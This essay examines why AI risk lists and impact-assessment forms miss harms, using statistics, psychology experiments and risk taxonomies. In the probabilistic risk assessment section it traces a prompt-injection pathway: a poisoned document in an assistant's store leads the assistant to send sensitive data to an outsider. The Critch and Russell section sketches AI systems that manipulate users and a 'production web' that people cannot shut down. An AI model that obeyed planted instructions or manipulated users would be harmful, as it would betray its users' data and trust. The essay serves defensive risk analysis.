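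The way the list was built can also miss new risks. The model first reduced the descriptions to about 43,000, and the researchers then kept the 20,000 that occurred in the most posts. This is sensible for finding common complaints, but it discards the rarest descriptions, and a new kind of harm is rare at first. Rowe and colleagues found posts relevant to the three missing MIT subdomains in their collection, but too few to be given a heading. Reading every rare description would take a long time, but people could read a random sample.

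### Estimating what nobody has seen

Comparing two sources can reveal a gap only if one of them fills it. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, deals with what is missing from the whole sample. Suppose a regulator sorts 200 reports of AI incidents by kind of harm, and 12 kinds occur exactly once. By the rule that Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply to machine learning, the chance that the next report describes an unseen kind is about

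kinds seen once / number of cases = 12 / 200 = 6%

Suppose one of the 200 reports, picked at random, had only just arrived. It would be of a new kind only if none of the other 199 were of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 200 reports. The next real report should therefore have roughly a 6% chance of being of a new kind.

The 6% is the chance of a surprise, not the share of kinds that are missing. One fairly common unseen kind could account for it, or a hundred very rare ones. It is also a rough figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for *N* independent cases: with probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

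1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 200 cases and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the maximum error is about 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be from zero to 42%. The regulator would need about 10,300 cases to guarantee an error of at most 5 points. The formula allows for the worst case and the estimate is usually closer, but a regulator with 200 reports shouldn't rely on the difference between 6% and 12%.

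The estimate also depends on how finely the regulator divides the harms. If the 12 single cases include a leaked diagnosis and a leaked salary, merging them under "privacy" removes two single cases and lowers the estimate to 5%. With headings as broad as "harm to people" and "harm to property", the estimate would soon fall to zero, although the regulator would know no more than before. Pal and colleagues show this effect with data from motion sensors that people wore during 14 activities. When they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, the 14 kinds became 78, and a larger share of the data fell into kinds with few examples.

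The same thing happens with the MIT list. Even AI welfare, the rarest subdomain that Slattery and colleagues report, appears in two documents, so presumably no subdomain is mentioned only once. The Good–Turing estimate for the 24 subdomains would then be zero. But the researchers had adjusted the headings until every relevant risk fitted one, which almost guaranteed a very low estimate. A useful estimate would require keeping the headings fixed while sorting new cases, with a separate category for those that don't fit.

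AI developers can use the estimate to decide when to stop testing. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants to test until the chance of a new kind of failure falls below, say, 1%. A developer who checks the ordinary estimate after every test may stop when it happens to be too low. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on that chance that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, throughout the series of tests, so the developer can check it as often as they like and stop at any point. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a simpler correction for repeated checking.

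They also offer a practical definition, in which a failure is new if the developer's existing safeguards would not deal with it. This avoids some arguments about headings, since a leaked salary isn't a new failure if the fix for leaked diagnoses also prevents it.

Even a small remaining chance of an unseen kind of failure can matter for a widely used product. If people start 10 million sessions a month with an assistant that passed at 1%, up to 100,000 of next month's sessions could contain a kind of failure that testing never revealed. Most of these failures might be trivial, since the method counts failures without weighing their severity.

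### Two teams and their overlap

Good–Turing needs a record of cases, which a city buying a new system doesn't have, but *capture–recapture* needs only two groups of people who search separately. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking the ones they catch, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software in which one team searches a program for security flaws without fixing them, and a second team then searches the same program.

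Suppose two teams assess the housing system. The first finds 60 risks, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks (30 of 60). If it also found half of all the risks there are, its 50 risks imply a total of 100:

Estimated total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The teams found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different risks, so about 20 of the estimated 100 have not been found. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With only 20 risks in common, it would be 150, with 60 not yet found. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum number of inspectors for suitable results, so an estimate from two teams is only a rough guide.

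Agreement between the teams is reassuring only if they reached it independently. In another invented example, a system has 100 risks, 50 of which are on a standard checklist. Without the checklist, each team has a 50% chance of finding each risk. With it, each team finds 80% of the listed risks but only 20% of the others, because it has less time to look for them. Either way, each team finds 50 risks on average.

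| Expected result | No checklist | Same checklist for both teams |
|---|---|---|
| Risks each team finds | 50 | 40 listed + 10 others = 50 |
| Risks both teams find | 25 | 32 listed + 2 others = 34 |
| Different risks found in total | 75 | 66 |
| Estimated total | 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 | 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74 |
| Estimated number unfound | 25 | About 8 |
| True number unfound | 25 | 34 |

With the checklist, the teams miss more risks, but the estimate of how many they missed is lower. Both teams find most of the listed risks because they are looking for them, and the formula gives a low estimate when two teams find many of the same risks.

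The assumption that a checklist distracts people from other risks needs evidence from experiments, but the error doesn't depend on it. If the teams still found half of the unlisted risks, each would find 65 and they would have about 44.5 in common on average. The estimate would be 95 risks in total with about 9 unfound, when the true number unfound would be 14 or 15. If *p* is the chance that a team finds a particular risk, and is the same for both teams, the expected counts give

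Estimated total = true total × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

If some risks are easier to find than others, *p* varies, so the average of its squares is larger than the square of its average and the estimate is too low. A checklist increases that variation, but even without one, both teams will notice an obvious privacy problem and both may overlook a subtle one.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of lawyers and the other of engineers, their lists may overlap little simply because they looked in different places. For a city that wants to avoid false reassurance, an overestimate is better than an underestimate, so it could give the checklist to only one team, or ask both teams for their own ideas before they see it.

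The Observatory and the Reddit study both used models from Google's Gemini family to sort their material. If these models tend to put unusual harms under familiar headings, they may have done so in both studies, which would make the studies' agreement weaker evidence that the existing lists are complete.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next case, drawn in the same way as the existing sample, will be of a new kind. That sample may contain no catastrophes. Suppose an ordinary AI incident costs €10,000, and one incident in 100,000 is a catastrophe that costs €100 billion. Catastrophes then add €1 million to the expected cost of an incident, a hundred times the ordinary cost. But a sample of 200 incidents has only a 0.2% chance of containing one, and ruling catastrophes out would change the true chance that the next incident is of an unseen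 kind by only a thousandth of a percentage point. A Good–Turing estimate of 6% therefore cannot show whether such a catastrophe is possible.

A larger sample doesn't solve this if the world changes. Li and colleagues assume in their basic method that each test is an independent draw from the way people will use the system. They can correct for a known difference between the tests and real use, but nobody can sample today the behaviour of next year's models, or a market in which 120 trading bots have replaced 50. Monitoring is similarly limited as a way to search for risks, because it finds a harm only once there are signs of it.

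Capture–recapture does somewhat better, because people can list disasters they have only imagined. A team could write down "the bots drive prices out of control" years before it happened. But the method counts only risks that a team has some chance of finding. If 1,000 further risks were beyond the knowledge or imagination of both teams, the two lists would still contain 60 and 50 risks with 30 in common, so the estimate would still be 100. Some researchers try to avoid depending on what people happen to think of by designing lists to be logically exhaustive.

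The same caution applies to a search that finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when red teams, groups that deliberately look for weaknesses in a model, identify no risks, this doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly if the teams have limited access or resources. Agreement between searchers can be just as misleading. In 1960, two careful teams assessing refrigerants might have listed the same twelve dangers and both missed damage to the ozone layer. The formula would then have estimated that there were no unfound risks.

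## Does a list narrow what assessors think of?

The example of two teams with the same checklist is based on the assumption that a list distracts people from risks that aren't on it. Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1970s, beginning with the case of a car that won't start.

### The missing branches

Engineers use a *fault tree* to work out how a complicated system might fail. It is a diagram with the failure at the top and branches for its possible causes. Whoever draws the tree has to decide which branches to include, and Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when some are missing.

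The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays belonged to each branch of a diagram of possible causes. One group saw the full diagram, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions that left out three of the named branches. The researchers warned all the students in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

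Leaving a branch off the diagram doesn't stop it from causing breakdowns, so students who saw a shortened diagram should have added that branch's share of breakdowns to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average estimates.

| Cause of the delay | Full diagram (93 students) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
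|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the group of 29, the hidden branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other problems" rose by only about 6, or 16% of the points that should have moved there. In the group of 26, about 15 of 53 points moved, or 28%. The students assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. The diagram given to those in the last column left out the battery, which students with the full diagram blamed more often than anything else.

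The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full diagram and gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Sixteen saw the diagram without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and gave "all other problems" 21.5% when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same diagram. But the groups were too small to show how much experience helps.

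In a second study, which confirmed the result, people given a shortened diagram also judged the car less likely to fail at all. If the same happens with impact assessments, an officer with a short form will miss particular harms and underestimate the total danger, and may then ask for less scrutiny.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. So someone drafting a form might be able to make privacy seem more important than safety by giving it more lines.

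### Forgetting, confusion or trust?

There are several possible reasons why "all other problems" gets too small a share. People may judge by what comes easily to mind, which psychologists call *availability*, and a hidden branch doesn't come to mind. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a fault under "battery" when the designer would have put it under "starting system". Or they may trust the designer to have included everything important.

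Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations separately. They tested availability by asking people to come up with causes, and confusion by asking people to sort causes into categories. They tested trust by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. Availability was a broad problem, and confusion added to it when the categories or causes were ambiguous. Trust explained none of the underestimation. It might still matter more outside the laboratory, since a government backs an official form and an officer may have to defend any departure from it.

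If people forget the causes left off a list, asking them to think of more should help. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo tested this in 1988 with professional managers. The managers also assigned too little probability to "all other problems", and generating additional causes reduced the error.

But the same remedy can backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who generated more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of many reasons as a sign that few were left. In further experiments, this happened to people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more based their judgments on the reasons they had recalled rather than on how hard it had been to recall them.

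The two findings are compatible, because Dubé-Rioux and Russo's managers were professionals. The findings suggest that asking for ten further risks on the housing form might help an officer with years of experience in allocating homes. A new colleague might struggle after the fourth and conclude that the form had covered nearly everything. Four experiments with software professionals point to a similar danger, because people who did more work on identifying risks could become more optimistic about the project.

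*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject gave more accurate estimates from a shortened diagram, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

### The pull towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered a different explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by assigning equal probability to every category they are given, then adjust too little towards what they believe. The estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories, which Fox and Clemen call *partition dependence*. They found this effect in all five studies. It was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but even leading experts in decision analysis, who study how to make such judgements, were susceptible.

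Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model what happens when experts give their estimates online or in a workbook instead of to an interviewer, much as an official fills in a form. In their model, an answer mixes the expert's real belief with this pull and with the influence of earlier answers. Leaving out the earlier answers, a simple version is

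Estimate = (1 − *a*) × belief + *a* × (1 / number of categories)

where *a* is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Suppose the housing officer believes that 20% of future complaints will concern something the form doesn't name, and *a* is 0.5. With five headings and an "other" box, the officer's estimate for "other" is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 16.7%, or about 18%. If the city then splits the five headings into 35 narrower ones, the estimate falls to about 11%. The form looks more complete to the officer, although it covers the same complaints as before.

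Asking for a range instead of a single probability doesn't remove this effect. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper limits, and the number of categories still influenced their answers.

A tendency to give each box an equal share probably explains part of the car result too. The three branches missing from the shortened diagram, together with "all other problems", took up four of the seven boxes on the full diagram, whereas "all other problems" was one of four boxes on the shortened one. The 46.8% figure is therefore not a neutral baseline, because the extra boxes may have inflated it.

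But equal shares can't fully explain the estimates. A student who divided the 100 delays evenly among four boxes would have put 25 under "all other problems". The students' averages were 14 and about 23, and the mechanics' was about 22. Forgetting is the most likely reason the averages fell below an even split. Fox and Clemen argue that the earlier explanations can't fully account for partition dependence, so both effects probably contribute.

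### The "other risks" box

A catch-all category in an impact assessment is much like "all other problems" on the car diagram, so the experiments give reason to doubt that assessors will use it well. The experiments didn't test this directly, because participants estimated how often things go wrong and didn't have to name a new risk. Still, an officer who underestimates how much harm lies outside the headings will probably spend less time looking for it and find it easier to write "none".

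The hidden causes were also ordinary ones, such as a flat battery, which students could have remembered with a moment's thought. An officer can't remember a harm that has never happened, so a catch-all may work even less well for new kinds of harm than for forgotten ones.

The label "other risks" doesn't help either. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* considers one possible explanation, that "all other problems" is a weaker memory cue than the name of a specific category. "Privacy" might remind the housing officer of stolen medical records, but "other risks" is too general to bring any particular risk to mind. Warning assessors that the list is incomplete probably isn't enough, since the students with the car diagram were given that warning.

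The box is still worth including, because an officer who has already thought of an unlisted harm needs somewhere to record it. But an outside reviewer should treat an empty box as weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Finding the answer with and without a list

A medical experiment is more like the task of naming risks. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students could order up to 30 tests for each patient.

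One group of students gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also had to write down every diagnosis they considered, and a third did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses in front of them. The list included the right diagnosis for three of each student's six patients. The researchers told this group that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

| | Final diagnosis only | Wrote down own ideas | List without the right answer | List with the right answer |
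|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer among the ideas written down | – | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Average confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Average time per patient | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 28 s | 4 min 20 s | 3 min 52 s |

The Berlin study is the best evidence here against the idea that lists narrow people's thinking. Students whose list lacked the right answer still thought of it 66% of the time, almost as often as students with no list. That drop is much smaller than the one in the earlier invented example of two teams assessing a housing system, where a checklist cut each team's chance of finding an unlisted risk from 50% to 20%.

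The data don't rule out a smaller effect. Correct final diagnoses fell from 49% to 43%, a drop that could easily be chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimate a fall of 3 percentage points, with a margin of error from 15 points worse to 9 points better.

More worryingly, students with an incomplete list were about 10 points more confident than students without one, after the same adjustment, although they were no more accurate. They didn't order fewer tests, and they spent longer on each patient, so laziness isn't the explanation. An officer who has worked hard through a form may feel similarly sure of the result, even if the form left out the most important harm.

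Other medical studies are less clear. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of postgraduate trainees, found no significant difference between trainees with and without a list of possible diagnoses. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* compared therapists who used checklists for mental disorders with those who relied on their own judgement. The checklists improved accuracy overall and helped therapists avoid false diagnoses, but could also lead them to miss disorders. Therapists with checklists were again more confident. These checklists set out criteria for a diagnosis, so they resemble Austria's thresholds for detailed assessment more than a list of headings.

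### Which risks lists help people find

In the Berlin experiment, when the list included the right diagnosis, final accuracy was 26 points higher than among students who gave only a diagnosis. This supports the modest argument that a list helps people remember things they already know but might not think of at the time.

In *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013) tested a list for spotting physical dangers on building sites. The six crews in the study at first identified and discussed an average of 38% of the hazards before starting work. After they learned to go through a list of energy sources, their performance improved by 31%. Each crew started the programme at a different time, so an outside event is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the programme also included a tool for running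 better safety meetings, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the list.

The headings on that list describe sources of harm rather than particular accidents. *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* gives gravity, motion, electricity and chemicals as examples. Such headings can help identify new pathways to harm, because a worker who looks for anything that could fall may spot an unsecured load where nobody has had an accident before. They suit building sites because, according to the Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition*, every safety hazard there can be linked to a possible release of energy, but harm to democracy or to people's skills has no such common source.

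Some of a list's benefit may also come from telling people to look for problems. In an online experiment, 150 participants, most of them experienced software developers, reviewed code that contained security flaws. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a flaw. Giving them a security checklist as well did not significantly improve on this, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code. But in the Berlin study, telling students to write down ideas made little difference to the final diagnosis, perhaps because students faced with a sick patient were already looking for a cause. A housing officer who thinks of the form as paperwork is more like the code reviewers, and might benefit a good deal from an hour set aside to look for harms.

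Lists of separate parts are less useful when the danger comes from how the parts are connected. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical control cables were too close together. An inspector could have listed all five systems, found each in good order and still missed this danger. The forty cities with one housing supplier have a similar problem.

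Few studies have directly tested whether a list narrows what assessors of AI systems think of. Bogucka and colleagues tested only how readers rated their template. Experiments have also tested the Futures Wheel, a way of tracing the consequences of consequences, but it doesn't use a standard list. A government could adapt the Berlin design fairly cheaply by choosing AI systems whose harms are already known, writing two forms that each omit a different half of those harms, and counting how often officers name the omitted ones. Another group would start with a blank page, to show what officers think of unaided.

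Until somebody runs such a test, the Berlin figures give a rough idea of when a list is worthwhile. If the list contains the right answer in a share *q* of cases, expected accuracy is 75% × *q* + 43% × (1 − *q*). This is higher than the 49% accuracy of students who gave only a diagnosis when *q* is above about 19%. So even quite an incomplete list can do more good than harm, provided all mistakes are equally serious.

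Missing an unlisted harm is worse than missing a listed one if the unlisted harms include catastrophes. If the right answer is on the list in 90 of 100 cases, the list would add about 23 correct answers among those 90 and lose 0.6 among the other 10. Missing an unlisted harm would then have to be about 39 times as bad as missing a listed one for the list to do more harm than good. That is unlikely for most government software but quite possible for a system that could cause a catastrophe. For such a system, even a loss too small for the Berlin experiment to detect could matter.

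## Can a list be made exhaustive?

An incomplete list is most dangerous where an unlisted harm could be catastrophic. A list can easily be made exhaustive, but that does not make it useful. Every harm is either intended or unintended, so a form with those two headings covers every possible harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a division by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which is also exhaustive but tells an analyst nothing. Critch and Russell consider a classification useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful ways of dealing with them.

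A drafter can also make any ordinary list exhaustive by adding an "other risks" box, but the experiments with the car diagram suggest that people tend to underestimate how much belongs in it.

### One unfamiliar risk on four lists

Suppose the city's housing system has been running for a year when private landlords start asking would-be tenants for their rank on the public waiting list. A high rank suggests illness, debt or a low income, so landlords turn away the families who most need a home to rent while they wait.

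| List | Where the risk belongs | Would the headings have suggested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended / not intended | Under "not intended" | No |
| The city's five headings | Unclear: applicants reveal the rank themselves, and the city treats everyone alike | Perhaps, to an officer who read "equal treatment" very broadly |
| 200 specific harms, including "landlords misuse the ranking" | Under that entry | Yes |
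| The same list without that entry | Nowhere | No |

The two-way division covers the risk but doesn't help the officer find it. The specific entry names the risk, but only because a drafter had already thought of it. A heading such as "who else might use the system's output, and for what?" would be more useful than either, because it could lead an officer to think of landlords, employers or insurers without naming them.

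Designers of real lists face the same trade-off. Slattery and colleagues observe that many AI risk taxonomies are designed for broad coverage and have overlapping categories, while others are short and have gaps.

### Sorting risks by who is responsible

Critch and Russell tried to design an exhaustive and useful classification of societal-scale harms from AI, meaning harms to a whole society or to very many of its members. They borrowed the logic of the fault tree, in which the endpoints together cover every possibility if the branches at each fork do. Their tree has five yes-or-no questions. A "no" ends the search at a type of risk, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

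| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies set off a market crash |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | A popular advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to quit their jobs |
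| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | An email assistant wins approval by making users anxious about one another |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system although staff warn that it may harm users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build an AI system to hurt people |

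If the answer to the last question is also yes, the risk is state weaponisation.

The assessment of the electricity-trading bots stops at the first question, because no single company is accountable for what the bots do together. Stopping there is an advantage over most government forms, which start from one system and one owner.

The first question also closes a gap in an earlier classification. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted AI dangers by whether they arose on purpose, by mistake or from the system's environment. Critch and Russell object that this assumes a single intention behind each system, whereas several systems built for different purposes may have no common intention. Dividing harms into intended and not intended covers every case, because the second category is the negation of the first, but dividing them into deliberate and mistaken leaves out harms that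 nobody intended and that didn't result from anyone's mistake. Critch and Russell describe the first type partly as a hedge, in case the others turn out not to be exhaustive.

Their most striking example of diffused responsibility is the "production web", a scenario in which companies adopt AI managers and the most automated ones trade with each other because they are fastest. Eventually mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies supply one another without human involvement. No company has a reason to protect people, and together they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people depend on these companies for basic needs and cannot agree on when to shut them down.

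The tree probably did not reveal this risk, because Critch had published a version of the story in 2021, two years before the classification appeared. The heading "diffusion of responsibility" might still help a reader think of a similar case, but the reader would have to supply the story.

The tree guarantees every case a place, but sometimes the place isn't sensible. Suppose a careful company foresees that criminals could misuse its model, works hard to prevent it, and fails. Read literally, the tree's questions about the creators lead to "wilful indifference", although criminal weaponisation describes the case better.

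### Sorting catastrophes by what breaks

Assessors can also start from what people depend on rather than the cause. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes events that could kill a large part of humanity in terms of three components: a critical system that breaks down, a way for the breakdown to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it.

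| Component | Asteroid | Virus that escapes from a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Food production, which needs sunlight | The human body |
| Global spread | Dust in the atmosphere | Infection, helped by air travel |
| Failure of prevention | No technology to deflect the asteroid | Careless handling, too few staff or weak monitoring |

Avin and colleagues sorted eight scenarios in a table by the critical systems they affect and how they spread. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have very different causes, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. A way to produce food without sunlight would help in each case, and it would also help if something nobody has thought of blocked the sunlight.

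An assessor can therefore prepare for a failure at a known weak point without knowing what would cause it. If the city kept a few officers to allocate homes by hand, they would be useful whether the supplier went bankrupt, hackers locked the system or a court banned it. The list of things to protect is probably shorter, and changes less, than the list of things that could damage them.

The history of ozone offers some support. In 1960 nobody could have listed CFCs as a threat to the ozone layer, but scientists knew that people depended on it for protection from ultraviolet light, so a list of critical systems could have included it without naming any threat. British scientists had begun measuring ozone over Antarctica in the 1950s for other reasons, and in 1985 their record revealed a seasonal loss far larger than anyone had predicted.

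The method still depends on people knowing the weak points. Its three components are exhaustive almost by definition, since in every global catastrophe something vital fails, the failure spreads and nobody stops it, but the entries under each component are not exhaustive. Avin and colleagues try to cover the critical systems comprehensively but don't attempt this for failures of prevention. They left that component out of their table because it would have split each scenario into many smaller ones. For instance, a single pandemic scenario would have become separate ones for a laboratory accident and for poor monitoring of animal diseases.

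They suggest looking for "unknown unknowns" in the empty and uncertain parts of the classification, by asking whether an unfamiliar combination of system and spread could occur. But they concede that even examining every combination wouldn't guarantee against "black swans", extreme events that nobody foresaw.

### Taking one AI system apart

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use *probabilistic risk assessment* to trace chains of events that could end in an accident and estimate how likely each chain is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* applies the method to general-purpose systems. Its taxonomy has four categories: what the system can do, what information it contains on dangerous subjects, what access and resources it has, and which parts of the world it could affect. The taxonomy divides these into ten groups, then narrower "aspects", then individual hazards.

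One of its examples concerns an AI assistant that answers questions by looking up documents in a store it maintains. When the assessor reaches the aspect "autonomous data management", they consider what could go wrong if this ability became as strong as it plausibly could while everything else stayed the same. They look for harm from competence, such as carrying out a harmful instruction very effectively, and from incompetence, such as failing to notice that a document is false. The assessor then writes out a complete pathway.

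| Step | In this case |
|---|---|
| Source | The assistant can add outside documents to its store |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and files it |
| Propagation | An ordinary question later brings up the document, and the assistant follows the instructions |
| Hazard close to the harm | The assistant sends sensitive data to an outsider |
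| Area of impact | People's privacy and security |

The assessor then picks one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands, estimating the likelihood step by step. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an attacker tries this within a year, a 50% chance that the assistant then files the document, and a 30% chance that it later obeys the instructions and sends the data. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%, or about one in 17, which is a little below the top band, whose lower limit is one in ten. These figures are invented, but an assessor could base the estimate for the last step partly on how often testers got past the relevant safeguard.

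For a more thorough assessment, the assessor also pairs the aspect with others. Pairing data management with access to tools shows why this assistant is dangerous. If it couldn't send messages, the hidden instructions might corrupt its answers but couldn't make it email the data to anyone. The framework also lists ways harm can grow. One of these, "correlation", covers damage that appears when many copies act alike and that tests of a single copy would not reveal. An energy company that considered correlation seriously might well think of the trading bots.

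Assessors can also work backwards from a harm. Starting from "economic opportunities", the housing officer could ask what stops a household from renting privately, notice that landlords choose their tenants, and then ask what a landlord might do with an applicant's rank. The officer could find this risk even if nobody had listed it. This is probably the framework's best feature for finding new pathways, but it still depends on the officer thinking of landlords.

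*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* aims for broad coverage at the upper levels of its taxonomy but does not claim to list every hazard. It offers the individual hazards only as examples, which assessors have to supplement. It also warns that assessors may become anchored on the categories provided and overlook more unusual risks.

There is little evidence so far that the framework helps assessors find more risks. Experts who reviewed it praised its structure, but the paper leaves studies of how many hazards assessors find with it to future work. Other researchers had already described the type of attack in the poisoned document example, so the example shows that assessors can use the framework to analyse such a hazard, but not that they would have discovered it that way.

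### Unconceived alternatives

All three designs are exhaustive only where their categories are very general. The more specific categories depend on what people can think of, and some philosophers doubt that people can ever be sure they have thought of everything that matters.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem used theories of light to show why it is difficult to list every possibility. In geometry, disproving one of two contradictory statements proves the other, because there is no third possibility. Nineteenth-century physicists argued over whether light was made of particles or waves, and Duhem pointed out that disproving one theory would not prove the other, because light might be something else altogether. Particles and waves were only the possibilities that physicists had thought of, and quantum theory later fitted neither picture.

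The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford turned this worry into a historical argument in 2006. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have considered all the plausible ones. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to do this. Each major theory of motion from Aristotle to Newton gave way to one that nobody had thought of before, even though the evidence already available supported the new theory too. Stanford infers that today's scientists have probably also failed to think of plausible rivals to their theories.

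One of his main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused similar features in their children. He didn't consider that inherited material might be a common cause of both.

An assessor who rules out every listed harm and concludes that a system is safe is also reasoning by elimination. The conclusion holds only if the list contains every serious harm, and Stanford's argument gives the assessor reason to doubt that it does, even if no one can name a missing harm.

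*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) reports an objection to this argument by the philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith. They argue that although Darwin may have missed an alternative, other scientists found it within a few decades. An individual's failure to imagine an alternative doesn't prove that a large scientific community will fail too.

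Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford's sample is biased because he studied theories that scientists later replaced. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, the replacement will usually be one that nobody had thought of before. Such cases can't show how often a theory has no serious unconceived rival. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to confirm that a place has none.

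Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that how likely a theory is to have unconceived rivals depends on how the scientific community is organised and how much time has passed. The same reasoning seems to apply to risks. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology has a serious unlisted risk. If thousands of engineers have studied it for decades and would have had a 90% chance of finding such a risk, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists to about 9%. If a small team has studied it for six months and would have had only a 20% chance of finding one, finding nothing lowers it only to about 44%. A list of dangers from dams therefore probably deserves more trust than one for an AI system released last month.

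Unlike a new theory, which may overturn the old one, a newly discovered risk usually just adds to the list. The city should still worry about stolen medical records after it learns about the landlords. Stanford's argument is therefore a reason not to treat a list as complete, but it is not a reason to discard one. It also does not show whether the missing risks are serious. Stanford concedes that history provides fallible evidence, not proof.

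### The economics of unawareness

Economists have studied a related problem. They usually describe uncertainty with a *state space*, a complete list of the ways the world could turn out, and assume that a person gives each state a probability. These probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves none for a state missing from the list.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such a model can't describe someone who is unaware of a possibility. Being unaware is different from being unsure. An officer who wonders whether landlords will ask for ranks is unsure, while an officer to whom the question has never occurred is unaware. The proof uses four assumptions that seem reasonable:

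- If the officer is unaware of something, they don't know it, and they don't know that they don't know it.
- The officer can't know that they are unaware of one particular thing, such as what the landlords might do.
- If the officer is unaware of something, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.
- The officer knows whatever is true in every state.

Suppose the officer is unaware of the landlord risk. The third assumption implies that they are also unaware of this unawareness. The first then implies that they don't know that they don't know they are unaware of the risk. But the second assumption makes "the officer doesn't know that they are unaware of the landlord risk" true in every state, so the fourth implies that the officer does know this statement is true. This is a contradiction, so nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

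In symbols, let *E* be the landlord risk, *S* the set of all states, *U* "is unaware of", *K* "knows" and ¬ "not":

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

Each ⊆ means that the states on its left are all among those on its right. The last symbol, ∅, means there are no such states.

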